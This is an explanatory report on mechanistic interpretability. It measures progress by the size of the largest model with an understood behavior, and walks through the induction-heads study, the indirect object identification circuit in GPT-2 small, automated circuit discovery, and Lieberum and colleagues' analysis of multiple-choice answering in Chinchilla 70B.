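# Size of the largest model with a mechanistically understood behavior as a measure of interpretability progress

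## What the measure counts, and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it. A language model such as GPT-2 or Claude is a neural network, which is a very long series of additions and multiplications. Training sets the constants in this calculation, called parameters, by adjusting them repeatedly until the network predicts text well. Because nobody chose the parameters by hand, a developer can read every one of them and still not know why the model produced a particular sentence. Researchers in the field work backwards from the parameters to try to explain such behavior.

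Interpretability has no agreed measure of progress. One informal measure is the largest-model record, which is the size of the largest model in which researchers have mechanistically understood some behavior. Between 2022 and 2026, the models in question grew from GPT-2 small to the scale of a trillion parameters. This may be steep progress, but which model holds the record depends on how one defines "largest", "behavior" and "understood".

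### Inside a transformer

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, which processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. It looks up a starting vector in a table and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they differ with every prompt, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

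A layer has two halves. In the first, attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, then copies information from the heavily weighted positions into the current one. The second half is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Its hidden units, called MLP neurons, each take a weighted sum of the residual stream and output a number that depends on that sum. The largest model studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, had 40 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,600 heads in total, and 5,120 numbers in the residual stream at every token.

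Many neurons don't stand for just one thing, so researchers look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space, or sometimes a single unit, that stands for a concept a person can recognize, such as "this text is in French". Models seem to hold more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it is a large part of why activations are hard to interpret.

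A circuit is the set of internal components and connections that together produce a behavior. The standard tool for finding one is activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation with one from another input and see whether the output changes. For example, a good model completes "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If Mary gives the drink instead, the model answers "John". A researcher runs the model on both sentences, then reruns the first with one attention head's output taken from the second. If the answer moves toward "John", that head carries information about who gave the drink. If the answer doesn't change, the head probably doesn't carry that information. Researchers also use a blunter version, ablation, in which they delete a component's output or set it to an average.

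After finding a candidate circuit, researchers can reverse the test. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, a 2024 paper, uses the same pair of sentences to define a faithful circuit. The researchers overwrite the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from the swapped sentence, and the circuit is faithful if the model still answers "Mary". Circuits often include less than 5% of a model's connections, so the test often corrupts more than 95% of them.

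### Which model is largest

Model size is usually measured in parameters, but conventions for counting them differ. Olsson and colleagues leave out the table that turns tokens into vectors. By their count, their smallest "full-scale" model has 13 million parameters, but with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and 512 numbers for each, the table would add about 34 million. The omission hardly matters for their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

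Training compute gives another order. The rule of thumb in Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws*, a company's research post, is

C ≈ 6PD,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about twice as much again to work out the corrections. So a model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10²³ operations. One with 100 billion parameters and half a trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²³, which makes it ten times larger by one count and half as large by the other.

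Mixture-of-experts models are hard to size for a different reason. Their layers hold many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so most of the parameters go unused for any given token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters in total but uses only a fraction of them per token. *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025), a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, counts total parameters. It also excludes "exceedingly large but useless models", since otherwise someone could win by uploading 100 trillion random numbers.

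That exclusion brings in capability, which ranks models differently again, because a newer model with fewer parameters often outperforms an older, larger one. Some researchers prefer to state their aims in terms of capability. In *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a group at OpenAI hopes eventually to fully interpret a moderate-sized model, and gives "GPT-3 level intelligence" as an example of a worthwhile capability level.

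The last difficulty, which has no workaround, is that several of the field's best-known results concern models of unpublished size. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts for its Claude models, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's. In 2022 Anthropic did list the layers and parameters of every full-scale model in its induction-heads study, so anyone can rank those models. An outsider can guess that a Claude model is very large but cannot place it above or below a particular open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and count. The record therefore has an exact value only among models of published size, and for the rest it can be given only as a product name.

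People care about size because they expect larger models to be harder to explain. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, gives reasons to expect this from about 70 billion parameters up. Components in different layers can combine in many more ways, superposition may get worse, and each output depends on so many heads that it becomes hard to credit any one of them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports experiments on six models and three types of circuit, in which difficulty did not rise steadily with parameter count and the kind of attention mattered more. In the older multi-head design, every head computes its own keys and values (the vectors it uses to match positions and to copy from them), while in grouped-query attention several heads share them. Circuits in the grouped-query models were concentrated in one or two heads and broke cleanly when the researchers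 removed those heads. Circuits in multi-head models of comparable size were diffuse and changed with the input. Six models is a small sample, but if the finding holds more widely, a larger model can be easier to explain than a smaller one, and a new size record need not mean that anyone solved a harder problem.

### Which behavior, and what counts as understanding it

A behavior can be anything from finishing one type of sentence to reasoning in general, and the measure requires understanding only one, however narrow. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves distinguish comprehensive interpretability, which aims at a whole model, from the partial kind that researchers often apply to larger models. They discuss circuit work on language models under the heading "Large Models – Narrow Behavior". The range of prompts an explanation covers also matters.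 In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues explained how a 70-billion-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions, but found the explanation only partly right when they randomized the answer labels.

"Understood" is the hardest of the three words to define, because researchers use it and similar words for different findings. The four levels of evidence below are this report's own scale, not a standard in the field.

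1. Researchers find a concept in the activations. Some direction is large whenever the text is in French, say.
2. They change it, and the output changes as they predicted. Turning the direction up makes the model write French.
3. They trace the steps from input to output: which heads and neurons act on which others, and what each contributes.
4. They show that the traced parts alone reproduce the behavior, by overwriting everything else and getting the same output.

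Level 1 is easy to reach, since a model can contain information it never uses. Level 2 establishes a cause but leaves the route unknown, and even the cause can be hard to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, mentions the hydra effect, in which other components compensate for one that researchers have knocked out, so the damage understates that component's contribution. It also lists incompleteness as the first limitation of mechanistic explanations, and a route traced at level 3 can easily look complete when it isn't.

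Level 4 catches more of these errors, but how strict it is depends on what researchers overwrite the rest of the model with. Leo Gao (2025), an OpenAI researcher, writes in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* that his group replaces everything outside a circuit with averages over the entire training distribution, which he considers slightly stricter than averages over prompts from the task alone. He also reports that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone in the field can devise. So researchers chose even the level 4 test partly because some results could pass it.

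### One study, several record holders

The induction-heads study shows how much the record model size can depend on the standard for understanding a behavior. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies some information about each token into the next position. The induction head uses this information to attend to the position whose preceding token matches the current one, then copies the token there. This works even on tokens the model has never seen together, so Olsson and colleagues could identify induction heads by giving a model random sequences of tokens, each appearing twice in a row.

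"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. The paper scores this ability by the difference in loss, or prediction error, between the 50th token and the 500th. It covers 34 transformers, including small ones with one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and a full-scale series that runs from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion.

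In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly early in training. In-context learning jumped at the same time, from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4. The timing suggests a causal link, but some third development could have caused both. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture of some small models so that a single layer could form an induction head, and in-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, which otherwise hardly show it. They also removed heads from the small models and measured the in-context learning that remained. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

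"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" removed no heads from the full-scale models, and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training, against 200 for the small models. Its evidence for the full-scale models was the timing, the similarity of the curves at every size, and some striking individual heads. One head in layer 7 of the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-sequence test and also matched up words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Such heads make a general role plausible, but there are only a handful of examples. The rival explanation the paper took most seriously was that larger models have room for other kinds of cooperating heads, which could form in the same window and account for much of the in-context learning.

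Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The size of the largest model this study explained depends on the standard of explanation. If finding the heads and matching their timing is enough, which is roughly level 1, the answer is 13 billion parameters. At level 2, the largest models that qualify have at most six layers and a residual stream of width 768, and the full-scale model of that shape has 42 million parameters. At level 3 the answer is smaller still, because the group had earlier worked out the algorithm from the parameters themselves only in tiny models without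 MLPs. A two-layer model of that kind with the same width has about 5 million parameters. The level 1 figure is about 300 times the level 2 figure and well over 2,000 times the level 3 figure.

The model size also depends on which behavior is chosen. A claim to explain literal copying is much smaller than a claim to explain most of in-context learning. The evidence for copying is fairly good at 13 billion parameters, because Olsson and colleagues could directly measure what a given head copied and from where.

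### Where the measure comes from

Nobody appears to have formally proposed the largest-model record as a measure of progress, but researchers have been explicit about wanting to understand large models. Olsson and colleagues wrote that their goal was to reverse-engineer frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, which often have "billions or trillions of parameters". Lieberum and colleagues came closest to using the measure openly in 2023, when they objected that existing circuit analyses dealt with small models "far from the state of the art" and tested whether the method would work at 70 billion parameters. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) took a less direct approach to large models, recovering fragments of their behavior and understanding these by analogy with smaller models. Reviewers still describe the field's shortfall in terms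 of scale. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a substantial gap remains between explaining a behavior in GPT-2 small and explaining reasoning or deception in frontier systems.

Forecasters have mostly asked about size and understanding separately. On Metaculus, the median forecast for the largest machine learning model trained before 2030 is about 2,000 trillion parameters, but the question doesn't cover whether anyone will understand the model. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* covers understanding of one model. Another Manifold question, by AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, ignores size and is about whether researchers will find representations inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar in 2006.

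Laboratories use this measure implicitly when they title and announce their work. OpenAI called a 2024 release "Extracting Concepts from GPT-4". It came a few weeks after a similar announcement from Anthropic, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. A reader who sees a commercial product's name in a title will reasonably assume that the method works on real systems, whatever the level of evidence.

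Other measures of progress ignore model size. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark, compares methods on set tasks, such as locating the circuit behind a behavior or the activations that carry a particular variable. On the second task, sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, did no better than the raw dimensions of the activations. Gao would judge progress by whether explanations survive increasingly strict tests, and he describes Anthropic's recent work on tracing circuits as giving up some rigor in order to reach frontier models. He thinks few people want to write a paper that explains a familiar behavior under a harder test, because it looks no more impressive than the last one, while a looser explanation of a much bigger model easily looks new.

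## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, 2022

In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, published *Interpretability in the Wild*, which explained how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish one kind of sentence. They believed it was the largest attempt yet to trace a natural behavior of a language model from input to output. GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *MIB* gives its size as 117 million parameters, while *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) gives 124 million. Either way, it is about a hundredth of the size of the largest model in the induction-heads study, but the evidence about how it works goes much further.

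### The task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with names from a list of 100 English first names and with common places and objects from a short list. The two names could appear in either order in the first clause.

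*Interpretability in the Wild* measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, so the model typically rated the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. However, the right name received only 49% of the probability on average, and most of the rest went to words that were neither name. Tests that don't restrict the choice to two names give lower figures. GPT-2 small scored 92% in *MIB*, which scores only the model's most likely continuation, and 79.7% on the prompts in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

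### The circuit step by step

A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 heads, in seven classes, carry out this procedure. In their notation, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Word at which they act |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" |
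| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" |

At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream, which marks the name as a repeat. The induction heads produce much the same signal with help from the previous-token heads, which have already copied information about the first "John" onto "went". The induction heads therefore attend to "went". Normally they would then predict "went" again, but here their output acts as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

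The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the final "to", where the model predicts the next word. They attend mainly to the second "John" and bring the repeat signal to the end of the sentence. A head attends more to earlier positions whose keys better match its query, a vector it computes at the current position. The S-inhibition heads' output changes the name movers' queries so that they match "John" less well.

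The name movers copy the names they attend to. With "John" suppressed, they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and raise its score. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

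Wang and colleagues also took apart the message that the S-inhibition heads send. It could identify "John" by the name itself or by the place where it first occurred. They replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the name, the position or both pointed the wrong way. The results fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each variable is 1 if its signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 if the name is random. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

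The negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the score of whichever name they attend to, which works against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedging saves the model from large penalties when it is wrong.

The researchers discovered the backup name movers by accident when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They added the eight strongest backups to the circuit, using a cutoff that they admit was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, but one prefers the subject's name and another lowers that name's score. The researchers suspected that the backups arose because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines this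 kind of self-repair in the published circuit, partly because other researchers had already established what each head does.

### Path patching

Activation patching can show that a head matters, but not which path its effect takes, because changing one head also changes every later head that uses its output. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which isolates a direct connection from one head to a receiver. The receiver can be another head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream.

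1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the three-name version and every other head held at its original output. The MLPs recompute as usual. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.
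4. Compare the logit difference with the original one, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

The researchers started at the output and worked backward. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the name movers) caused a large drop in the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 (the negative name movers) caused a large rise. They then took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads' values led to two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, and the induction heads' keys led to the previous-token heads. The researchers also found three heads with less distinct attention patterns through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

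Some of these heads play the same roles outside the task. On random tokens repeated twice, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest on the test for induction. Head 0.10 did not act as a duplicate-token head on random tokens, although on ordinary text it attended to earlier occurrences of names.

### Three tests of the circuit

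Wang and colleagues then tested whether the circuit's 26 heads are enough to reproduce the whole model's average logit difference. To run the circuit alone, they replaced every other head's output with that head's average over three-name sentences from the same template. These averages preserve the grammar, including that a name should come next, but lose any information about which name.

A faithful circuit does the task about as well as the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's average logit difference, F(M) = 3.56.

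Completeness is a harder test. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms that each produce the right answer. A circuit containing only one of them would pass for faithful, yet half the explanation would be missing. Completeness exposes this by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. For any set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tried only a few. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. Then they ran a greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as it could, and it found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the full logit difference. One such set consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not say what most of these sets had in common, so they knew that their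 account was incomplete but not what it lacked.

Minimality requires that, for each head in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads such that removing the head after removing K noticeably changes the result. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low. Two of the backup name movers passed with a change in logit difference of only 0.04, about 1% of the total.

A simpler circuit shows how little faithfulness can establish by itself. The researchers built a 13-head version, half the size of the full circuit, with no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so a researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred the less complete explanation. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads revealed the smaller circuit's gaps, but when a greedy search chose which heads to remove, both circuits did about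 equally badly.

### How far the score depends on the test

The 87% also depends on the test method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one, and a score above 100% means it ranks the right name higher by a wider margin than the whole model does.

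The circuit's score depends partly on what is overwritten during testing. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular words, but they tested it by overwriting whole heads. When Miller and colleagues overwrote only the connections outside the circuit, the median score was well above 100%. They found this worrying because that test most closely matches the circuit as described. Scores were lower when activations were replaced with those from a single three-name sentence instead of an average, and when they were overwritten at every word position.

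The circuit's score depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the ratio. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher score. Scores also vary widely between prompts, with the middle half spread over as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but often not on individual prompts.

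Miller and colleagues concluded that the values used to replace activations outside the circuit partly define the task. If researchers use zeros, the circuit must include the components that signal that a name should come next. If they use averages that preserve this signal, the circuit only has to choose between the names. Neither choice is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little unless readers know which one was used.

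"Faithfulness" can also mean two different things, which *MIB* scores separately. One score rewards circuits that do the task well, and the other rewards circuits that match the model, including the parts that hurt its performance. Leaving out the negative name movers can improve a circuit's first score but worsen its second.

### Sentences that break the algorithm

The three-step procedure discards repeated names, so it should fail if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John, used as a control, did not hurt performance. The researchers had used the circuit to predict a weakness correctly, although they conceded that someone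 could have found it without the circuit. The algorithm doesn't explain why the model still chose the right name more than three times in four.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by running the circuit itself on such sentences, where it outperformed the model. When "Mary" appeared twice, the circuit's logit difference was 2.72 and the model's was 2.12. When it appeared three times, the circuit's was 3.17 and the model's was 1.23.

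The test method caused this strange result. The published circuit has a path from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from the repeated "Mary", because the original sentences had no repeated "Mary". Running the circuit alone therefore cuts off the information that "Mary" also occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads still suppress "John", so the circuit does better on these sentences than the full model.

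Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits for the altered sentences. They found the same 26 heads each time, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110, and these circuits recovered about 77% of the model's logit difference. This is good evidence that the original study identified the right heads. However, its description of what those heads compute was too simple, since the three-step procedure cannot explain how the model handles two repeated names.

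Circuits in other models have similar limits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which includes models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, one circuit scored 0.87 on the word order used to find it and 0.54 on a different word order.

### How much of GPT-2 small this explains

The case is strong at level 3 of the evidence scale, because Wang and colleagues traced the steps and checked many of them with separate experiments. It reaches level 4 only with qualifications. The circuit reproduces most of the behavior, but the researchers left all the MLPs running while they tested it. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer changed the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads cannot do the task alone. The averages used as replacements also came from sentences of the same form,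 which makes the test easier. Gao's group avoids this kind of test.

Even so, this is a large advance on the earlier work at level 3, which covered attention-only models of about 5 million parameters. Wang and colleagues put the circuit at 1.1% of the model's heads, but they counted each head separately at every word position. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. The behavior it explains is only a choice between two names in sentences from 15 templates. It does not explain why GPT-2 small predicts a name at that point, or how the model continues other English text. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues wrote in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) that researchers work on single tasks because explaining a language model on everything in its training data is intractable.

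Using GPT-2 small also limits which behaviors researchers can study. Indirect object identification is the only task in *MIB* that the model does well. It scored 6% on simple multiple-choice questions and 0% on addition, so explaining those abilities requires a more capable model.

### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit largely by hand. Conmy, who also worked on the 2022 study, and colleagues divided such work into three stages: picking a behavior and a way to measure it, choosing which components to treat as units, and running many patching experiments to remove the units that don't matter. They automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works back through the network, replacing the activation on one connection at a time with its value from an altered sentence. If the model's predictions barely change, ACDC permanently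 deletes the connection.

On the IOI task, ACDC ran for 8 minutes on one GPU, using 50 sentences from a single template, and returned nine heads, all among the published 26. It missed the negative name movers. A looser setting recovered them but also included many undocumented heads. Conmy and colleagues cautioned that the published circuit is an imperfect benchmark, since people made it by hand and reported gaps in their understanding.

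ACDC has to run the model once for every connection it tests. A family of faster methods estimates all the connections at once. Edge attribution patching scores the connection from component u to component v as

(xᵤ − xᵤ′) · ∂L/∂xᵥ,

where xᵤ is u's output on the original sentence and xᵤ′ its output on the altered one. The last term is the gradient, the rate at which the task score L responds to small changes in v's input. The product therefore estimates how much the score would change if a researcher patched that connection. A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two sentences.

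Seth and colleagues ran six automated methods on GPT-2 small in 2026 and compared each method's top 15 components with 15 heads from the published circuit. The three gradient-based methods found 60% to 67% of the heads in one to two and a half minutes. ACDC found 13% in 55 minutes, a result Seth and colleagues attribute to forcing its output to a fixed size. CD-T found none of the 15 heads, and most of its top components were MLPs, but its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the two tests of faithfulness.

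CD-T's result is weak evidence that a completely different explanation works just as well, because the test was lenient. The setting Seth and colleagues used keeps about 70% of the model's components, so the "circuit" is most of the network and the top 15 are only its highest-ranked components. The two faithfulness tests also gave conflicting results. One gradient-based circuit scored a perfect 1.00 when the researchers patched the rest of the model, but 0.22 when they set it to zero.

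Some researchers test circuit-finding methods on models built to contain a known circuit, so that they don't have to rely on one identified by hand. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 17 small transformers of this kind, one of which performs the IOI task. Its method fits a sparse regression to recorded activations and needs no patching. The resulting circuits differed from the true ones by an average of 3.2 connections, compared with 3.0 for EAP-IG, and the method took a third of the time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on *MIB*'s tasks, in which the entries that did especially well at locating circuits combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects.

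These methods all find components, but they don't explain what the components do. That step still depends largely on human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). AI agents could take it over, but the best-known circuit has become a poor test of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked about this circuit, described the name movers and S-inhibition heads from memory, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

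## Multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla 70B, 2023

In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the methods that had worked on GPT-2 small would also work on DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, a total of 5,120, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

Lieberum and colleagues also criticized earlier circuit studies for a reason unrelated to model size. Those studies showed which components matter and how information moves between them, but rarely what the information is. Knowing that would let researchers predict how a circuit behaves on unfamiliar prompts, so the team tried both to find the components and to explain what they compute.

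### A task that only the largest model could do

The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt gave a question and four answers labeled (A) through (D), and ended with "Answer: (" so that the next token should be a letter. A model has to work out which answer is right and then find the letter that goes with it. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla finds the letter and left the retrieval of facts for later work.

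They compared three sizes of Chinchilla, scoring each model either by the letter it preferred or by the answer text it preferred:

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing scores 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model beat chance when scored on the answer text, so it had some of the relevant knowledge, but it could not turn that knowledge into a letter. A test that required no knowledge, only choosing which of four options matches a given word fragment, confirmed this. Only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance on it. The smaller models spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they had learned the format but not how to match a letter to its answer.

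The task may be a weaker test of scale than it seemed, even though nobody could study it in a small model of the same family. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the small models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in their training data, not because the task is inherently hard. Later models support this. In *MIB*, a Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 1/140 the size of Chinchilla, correctly answered every question in a set of simple multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects.

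### Finding the components

The researchers started at the output. Every head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so if the factor by which the model rescales the final stream is held fixed, the logits are a sum with one term for each component:

contribution of f = (1/RMS) × W × f(p),

where f(p) is the component's output on prompt p, W is the matrix that produces the logits, and RMS (root mean square) measures the size of the final residual stream. This method, called logit attribution, is cheap because a single run of the model gives every component's contribution. To see how far a component favored the right letter, the researchers subtracted its average contribution to all four letters. They averaged the results over 128 prompts from the six MMLU topics that they selected because Chinchilla did particularly well on them.

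Thirty-two heads and 13 MLPs, less than 1% of the model's heads and MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution to the right answer. This total leaves out components that push against the right answer. The method compares only the four letters, so it also does not measure what makes the model answer with one of those letters rather than something else.

Later components can cancel a contribution, so Lieberum and colleagues also used activation patching, replacing each component's output with its output on a question that had a different correct letter. The results matched the direct contributions only loosely. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. On questions where the answer was B, almost all 45 components appeared to push the model away from the correct answer. The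 researchers suspected that other components were compensating, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

Patching all 45 at once gave a clearer result. Chinchilla switched to the letter that was correct for the other question and recovered most of its normal accuracy. This is good evidence that the answer reaches the output through these components. It is a much weaker test than the one Wang and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small, because the 45 patched outputs come from a full run of the model on the other question and so already contain whatever the rest of Chinchilla computed, including which answer is right.

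### From the answer to its letter

The researchers sorted most of the 32 heads into four rough groups by where each one attends from the final token. "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer. "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one particular letter, whichever answer is right. "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four labels. "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen an answer that earlier heads have written there. Most of the MLPs were also specialized, each adding strongly to one or two letters.

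Using path patching, Lieberum and colleagues found that information about which answer is correct reaches the final token through heads they called content gatherers, chiefly head 18 of layer 24. The correct letter heads cannot get this information from the labels, because attention only runs backward and "(B)" comes before the text of answer B.

1. Content gatherers attend from the final token to the end of the correct answer's text.
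2. What they copy changes the queries of the correct letter heads.
3. The correct letter heads now attend to the matching label.
4. They copy the letter, which a scattered set of MLPs has strengthened at the label's position, and so raise its score.

The researchers described this as preliminary and marked several links as unproven. They did not work out how the content gatherers pick the right text, which is the step that uses the model's knowledge.

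### Three dimensions and a partial meaning

Lieberum and colleagues then looked more closely at the correct letter heads. They collected each head's keys at the four labels and its query at the final token, over 1,024 prompts, and split every vector into its average and a remainder:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk.

Only the last term, the product of the two remainders, distinguished the correct label from the others. The researchers then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the remainders. Three directions captured 65% to 80% of the variance, and the heads worked as well as before when only those three were kept.

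Compression to three dimensions is expected if a head only has to tell four letters apart, because four points always fit in three dimensions. The keys did form four clusters, arranged as a tetrahedron. The compression still gave the researchers something small enough to plot and test.

They guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". In that case the query would hold something like "second item", and would match the key at the second label whatever that label was. They changed the prompts to find out:

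| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons between answers instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capitals, such as O, E, B, P, instead of A to D | The three dimensions recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| 1 to 4 instead of A to D | Chinchilla did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing |

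When the options were labeled with random letters, the keys and queries pointed in roughly the same directions as with A to D but were shorter, so they matched less strongly. The researchers concluded that the heads use a general feature for position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. One possible reason is that Chinchilla rarely saw lists with other labels in training. They described the head's operation in a few lines of code, with variable names such as "item_nums", and warned that the names were correct only to a first approximation. For example, the code does not show what the head would do with options labeled 1, 2, C and D.

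Nanda, a co-author, wrote on LessWrong that nothing fundamentally broke at scale, although the engineering was painful and the analysis was a "many month manual slog". He guessed that such explanations are messy at every model size and became a little more optimistic about working on small models, where experiments run much faster.

### A larger model, a shallower explanation

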